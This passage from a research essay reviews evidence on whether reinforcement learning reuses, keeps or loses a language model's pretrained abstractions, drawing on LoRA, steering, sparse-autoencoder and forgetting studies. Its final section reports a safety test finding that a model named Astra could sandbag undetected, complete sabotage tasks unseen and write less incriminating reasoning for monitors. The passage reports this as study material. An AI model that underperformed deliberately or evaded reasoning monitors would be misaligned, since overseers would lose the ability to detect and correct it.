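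The interpretability scores are rough. Two researchers judged the features of one agent trained on 100 levels, and one found 52.5% of them interpretable while the other found 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped judging once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven". However, the agents' scores on new levels don't depend on anyone's judgement, and they rise over the same range of training levels.

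The experiment suggests how reward could produce general abstractions without a prediction loss. It varied the environment and kept the goal fixed, so it resembles the theorem about agents that adapt to changed environments more than the theorems about varied goals. In both theory and experiment, variety helps only if it affects the task. When Hilton and colleagues also randomised the objects' appearance, one of their standard methods for visualising features still failed. They suspect that the agent could still succeed using simple visual shortcuts, and suggest measuring variety relative to what the task requires.

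### Comparing one agent with another

All of these studies compare an agent with concepts that people supplied or recognised. The hypothesis also predicts that separately trained agents will resemble each other, which the chess experiments test on a small scale. McGrath and colleagues probed two AlphaZero runs and found that human concepts useful for winning became decodable at similar times and in similar layers. But separate runs didn't always lead to the same style of play. When they compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two answered it with one well-known reply about 90% of the time, and the other two preferred a different reply about as strongly. Chess theorists consider the two replies about equally good, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

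Stitching is a more direct way to compare two agents. The researcher cuts each network into an encoder e, which turns an observation o into activations, and a controller c, which turns activations into actions. Joining the encoder of agent A to the controller of agent B gives

action = c_B(T(e_A(o))).

Here T is a simple translation, such as a linear map fitted on observations that both agents have seen. It is usually needed because two networks can represent the same variables in a different order or along different directions. If the combined agent performs well, A's encoder has kept the information B's controller needs in an easily converted form. This test is a practical counterpart of the translation theorem, with the advantage that it requires computing the translation.

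What the test reveals depends on the rewards. Take the earlier machine, which has a light or heavy load and is hot or cold, and let all four combinations be equally likely. Agent A earns 1 for choosing the right setting for the load. Agent B earns the same, plus 1 for running a fan when the machine is hot and leaving it off when it is cold. If each encoder keeps only what its own reward requires, stitching gives these average rewards:

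| Encoder | Controller | Reward earned | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | B | 2 | 2 |

B's encoder works with both controllers, but A's encoder discards the temperature, so B's controller has to guess whether to run the fan. If the strong version of convergence were true, A would have learned about temperature anyway, and all four combinations would earn the maximum reward. Two agents trained on A's reward would also earn the maximum in all four combinations, although neither had learned about temperature. Stitching agents that share a reward therefore can't distinguish natural abstractions from summaries that are useful only for that reward.

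The experiment also needs the same baseline as a probe, which is an untrained encoder. If an untrained encoder with a fitted translation does equally well, we can't infer anything from the success about what A learned.

An experiment on the effect of reward should also keep everything else the same. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compares five agents to see how intrinsic motivation affects what they attend to and represent. Intrinsic motivation is reward that an agent generates for itself, for instance for reaching unfamiliar states. But the five agents also use different learning algorithms, and one has a different type of network, so differences in their representations may not come from the reward.

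## Language models trained further by reinforcement learning

Before reinforcement learning, a language model trains to predict text, which comes close to what the theorem about mediators assumes. Its observables are words, so it learns about gears only from what people have written about them. Still, reward training starts from a network that already has many abstractions, so it doesn't have to build them from nothing.

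This leads to two predictions. The reuse prediction is that reward training mostly works with the abstractions the network already has. The retention prediction is that the network keeps its abstractions even when keeping them does not increase its reward. Reuse could easily happen without retention. Suppose the controller that first trained on machine recordings then trains on a reward that depends only on speed. The reuse prediction is that it will rely on the speed variable it already had, and the retention prediction is that it will still be able to tell hot from cold a million steps later.

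The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for new abstractions, such as a feature for the clutch that the controller develops after moving to a gearbox that has one. If the controller stopped representing temperature while it still had to predict things that depend on temperature, that would count against the hypothesis. If nothing it had to predict depended on temperature, the loss would be compatible with the subset claim, though not with the strong version of convergence.

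### How small a change is enough

One way to test reuse is to restrict how much reward training can change. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* does this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the network's weight matrices W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + γ·B·A.

Here γ is a constant, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the corrected matrix turns an input x into

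W′x = Wx + γ·(a·x)·b.

The correction reads one number, a·x, from activations that are already there and writes it along one direction.

The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, rewarding correct answers. Rank-1 corrections reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. The same was true of Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. But in supervised training on large datasets, low-rank corrections did worse than training every weight once they ran out of capacity. *Tina* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reward with LoRA that performs competitively with other reward-trained versions of the same base model.

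Thinking Machines Lab had expected this, because 320,000 attempts supply at most 320,000 bits of reward and the rank-1 corrections have about 3 million parameters. The result is evidence for reuse mainly because the corrections are restricted to one direction per matrix. Building a large set of new variables that way would be hard, while changing when the network uses its existing ones would be much easier. The number of parameters is not itself evidence for reuse, since networks of roughly that size have learned Atari games from scratch.

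In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reward training in which every parameter was free to change. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters stayed the same. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps directly from a pretrained model, the figure was 86.0%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When the researchers repeated two of the reward-training runs and updated only the parameters that had changed the first time, they got nearly the same models. They think so few parameters change mainly because the models train on text close to what they already write.

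Weights can appear unchanged partly because of rounding. These models store their weights in a 16-bit format in which a weight near 0.02 can move only in steps of about 0.00012, so a change of less than half that leaves the stored value the same. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) concludes that rounding exaggerates the pattern but doesn't cause it. It also finds that reward training tends not to change the weights that matter most to each matrix's main directions, which would help preserve the pretrained structure.

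The nearly full-rank changes that Mukherjee and colleagues found can be consistent with the result that rank 1 is enough, because rank counts every independent direction of change, however small. *GeoRA* (2026) reports that a few directions account for most of the change in full reward training, while the many others each contribute little. A rank-1 correction could therefore capture much of what matters. Unrestricted training still need not find the same solution as rank-1 training.

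The number of parameters that change is only indirect evidence about a model's abstractions. The 14% of R1-Zero's parameters that changed could alter any feature in the network, especially since Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every matrix of the models they examined layer by layer. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tracks checkpoints of one model and finds that the proportion of changed parameters gradually grows as reward training continues.

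### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested reuse more directly. A thinking model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its base model is the pretrained network it came from. They asked how much of the difference between the two they could recover by steering the base model, without changing any of its weights:

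1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few features.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add.

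These are the accuracies for some of the pairs, in percent, on school-level problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500):

| Thinking model | Test | Base | Steered base | Thinking model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained, 1.5B | GSM8K | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71% |
| Reward-trained, 1.5B | MATH500 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% |
| Reward-trained, 32B | GSM8K | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
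| Reward-trained, 32B | MATH500 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| Imitation-trained, 32B | GSM8K | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| Imitation-trained, 32B | MATH500 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Across three tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for four reward-trained models, while changing only 5% to 12% of the tokens. It recovered 11% for four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing categories at random cut the recovery to 20–28%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has.

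This is the best evidence for reuse here, but the conclusion is slightly overstated. The steered model depends entirely on the thinking model to determine what to do at each point. On the harder problems, 40% to 50% of the gap also remains unexplained for the two largest reward-trained models. Some of that could come from new machinery, or the vectors could be too crude. The abstractions involved are steps in a mathematical argument, so the result doesn't show whether a model reuses its concept of a gear when it is trained to repair machines, though it may well do so.

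### Features before and after

Several studies from 2026 compare the features inside a model before and after reward training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 13 checkpoints of its reward training, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The reward training used GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

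The changes were gradual and affected roughly ten features most. They were largest near the output. The biggest change in any feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to text such as arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the starts of new steps. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text.

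Steering the base model with the strengthened features recovered about 80% of the improvement from reward training. Early training had mostly taught the model to put its answer in the required wrapper, so the recovered improvement mostly reflects formatting rather than reasoning ability. Steering raised the share of wrapped answers from 9% to 60%, and accuracy with the wrapper required from 5.0% to 19.2%, about what reward training achieved. Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored regardless of the wrapper.

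When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, accuracy ignoring the wrapper did rise, from 30.0% to 40.8%. For another model, they took 29 problems that it solved only after reward training and had the base model try each one 64 times. The base model solved all 29 at least once and got 23.5% of single attempts right. So the base model already had the ability in some form, and reward training made it more reliable.

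Using a different tool, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared reward training and imitation on the same mathematical data. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two or more models with one shared set of features. Its weights show how far each feature belongs to each model. If w₀ and w₁ are the sizes of the feature's output weights for the base and trained models, the score is

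w₁ / (w₀ + w₁).

A score of 0.5 means that the two models share the feature equally, and a score near 0 or 1 means that only one of them has it. Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation also added many features (scores near 1) and removed a noticeable number (scores near 0), whereas reward training added and removed few.

The models' scores on other subjects fit this. On a test of common sense, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.6% before any of this training, 76.1% after reward training on mathematics and 30.1% after imitation. A smaller model improved from 20.1% to 50.5% with reward training. But each question has five options, so the smaller model's first score was no better than guessing, and it may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than anything about common sense.

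Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 features most specific to the reward-trained model changed almost completely from one checkpoint to the next until late in training. This may be evidence of drift, but they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note that features from separate crosscoders aren't directly comparable. The same method did find stable features under imitation, so the changes can't all be noise. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by using a shared autoencoder and found a smoother process, though in a smaller model.

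Reinforcement learning can also add features. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, examined a 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. Their crosscoder reserved some features for the trained model. In a test with 40 prompts, strengthening one of these features increased by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the model named a valid tool.

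They also passed the base model's activations through their crosscoders. The base model then named a valid tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero, but it never produced the required format for a call. So the choice of tool seems to depend partly on features the models share, while the format depends on new ones. The hypothesis permits this kind of novelty, because a feature for that format is only useful once a task requires it. A model trained on a different format would presumably learn a different feature.

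### What reward training forgets

The evidence so far supports reuse. Researchers usually test retention by checking whether a model gets worse at tasks it isn't training on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of versions by reward or by imitation and compared how much the versions had forgotten at the same level of success. The reward-trained models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while the imitation-trained models improved at the new task only by losing older abilities.

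Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model's answers. If π₀ is the base model and π the trained one, the amount of forgetting follows

E[KL(π₀‖π)],

the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers on the new task. A curve based on this quantity alone accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

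Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. Reward training strengthens whichever correct answers the model gives. If it stops when 1% of answers are wrong and keeps B three times as common as C, the divergence is 3.0 bits. Training the model to imitate a teacher who always writes C might instead leave 1% wrong answers, 1% B and 98% C, a divergence of 4.7 bits. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved further from the base model.

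In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct answers lay closest to the base model's and trained a network to imitate them. This network forgot even less than the reward-trained one. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the base model, and reward training is one way to do that. This means old knowledge can survive whether or not it consists of natural abstractions.

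The result also concerns behaviour rather than internal features. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internals of the same kind of 3-billion-parameter model after training on science questions. Reward training preserved more of the base model's circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) than imitation training did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Divergence in the model's answers didn't fully predict how much it forgot.

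There are two reasons to expect drift over longer training. First, as with agents trained from scratch, a policy gradient exerts no average pressure on behaviour that doesn't affect the return, so it doesn't repair a feature that such behaviour depends on. Second, features share weights, so a change that improves algebra can damage something else. A language model has some protection, because it must keep writing sensible text to earn any reward, which requires much of what it learned in pretraining. But a model trained only on algebra gets no signal if its knowledge of cooking deteriorates.

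Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises

E[reward] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This works much like an auxiliary prediction loss, with the base model's predictions as the target. The trouble is where developers measure it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle both images and text on a series of reasoning tasks, and standard reward training caused severe forgetting. They point out that the penalty covers only data from the current task, while forgetting happens on data from earlier ones. In the algebra example, it would stop the model from changing how it writes algebra, but not from forgetting how to cook.

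*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a compatible result for models that control robots from images and instructions. These models forgot little over a series of tasks when training combined a large pretrained model, LoRA and rewards for the model's own behaviour. Removing any one of the three led to severe forgetting. Reward training therefore commonly preserves earlier learning under favourable conditions, but it can fail to do so when the tasks or the method change.

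### Moved or lost

A drop in a test score doesn't show that an abstraction has been lost, because the model may still represent the variable but no longer use it, or may represent it in a different direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that GRPO doesn't guarantee that a direction found before training will still mean the same thing afterwards. If training moves temperature from one direction in the controller's activations to another, an old probe will fail even though the network still holds the same information about temperature.

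Studies of other kinds of training show that this can be misleading. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A fitted translation between the old and new activations restored their accuracy, so the information was still there. In another of the paper's experiments, even newly trained probes did badly, which means the information was gone. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that one method shifted a model's representations of mathematical text further than any other method tested, while the model's predictions of that text improved.

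A model's behaviour can also change faster than its representations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar and then on sequences that no longer use some of its rules. The models soon stop following the deleted rules, but their representations of those rules change much more slowly. Someone who tested only behaviour would conclude that the knowledge had disappeared.

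A fair test of retention would therefore train new probes on the same layer before and after reward training, and compare them with probes on an untrained network. Researchers could also freeze both versions of the layer and train a new output for each to predict ordinary text, which avoids guessing which variables matter. If the prediction loss were 0.2 bits per token higher after reward training, the layer would probably have lost about that much usable information about the text. The features for objects and units that Du and colleagues found weakened would be a good place to start, since a feature that is less active on average may still distinguish kilograms from metres reliably.

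Nobody seems to have published such a test for a model given a very large amount of reward training. Du and colleagues' longer run lasted 2,000 steps on a small model. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that low-rank corrections could reproduce R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million attempts, but did not test this. Mukherjee and colleagues examined R1-Zero, but only its parameters. The evidence for retention is therefore weakest for the models with the most reward training, which have had the most time to drift.

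### Written reasoning is a different matter

Changes in what a model writes about its reasoning are easy to mistake for changes in its abstractions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

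None of this measures Astra's internal features. A model could keep every abstraction it learned in pretraining and write less about them. It could also keep writing fluent explanations after its internal variables had changed. Du and colleagues' results show how poor a guide a model's writing can be to its internal features, since most of the early change they found was in the layout of the written answer.

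It is also unclear how much reward training contributed to the change in Astra. OpenAI says that it altered both the pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning to improve the model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. The experts Fortune spoke to worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, and did not claim that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Separating these causes would require comparing checkpoints of a single model from before and after its reward training, with the architecture and pretraining data held fixed, rather than comparing Astra's features with Sol's.
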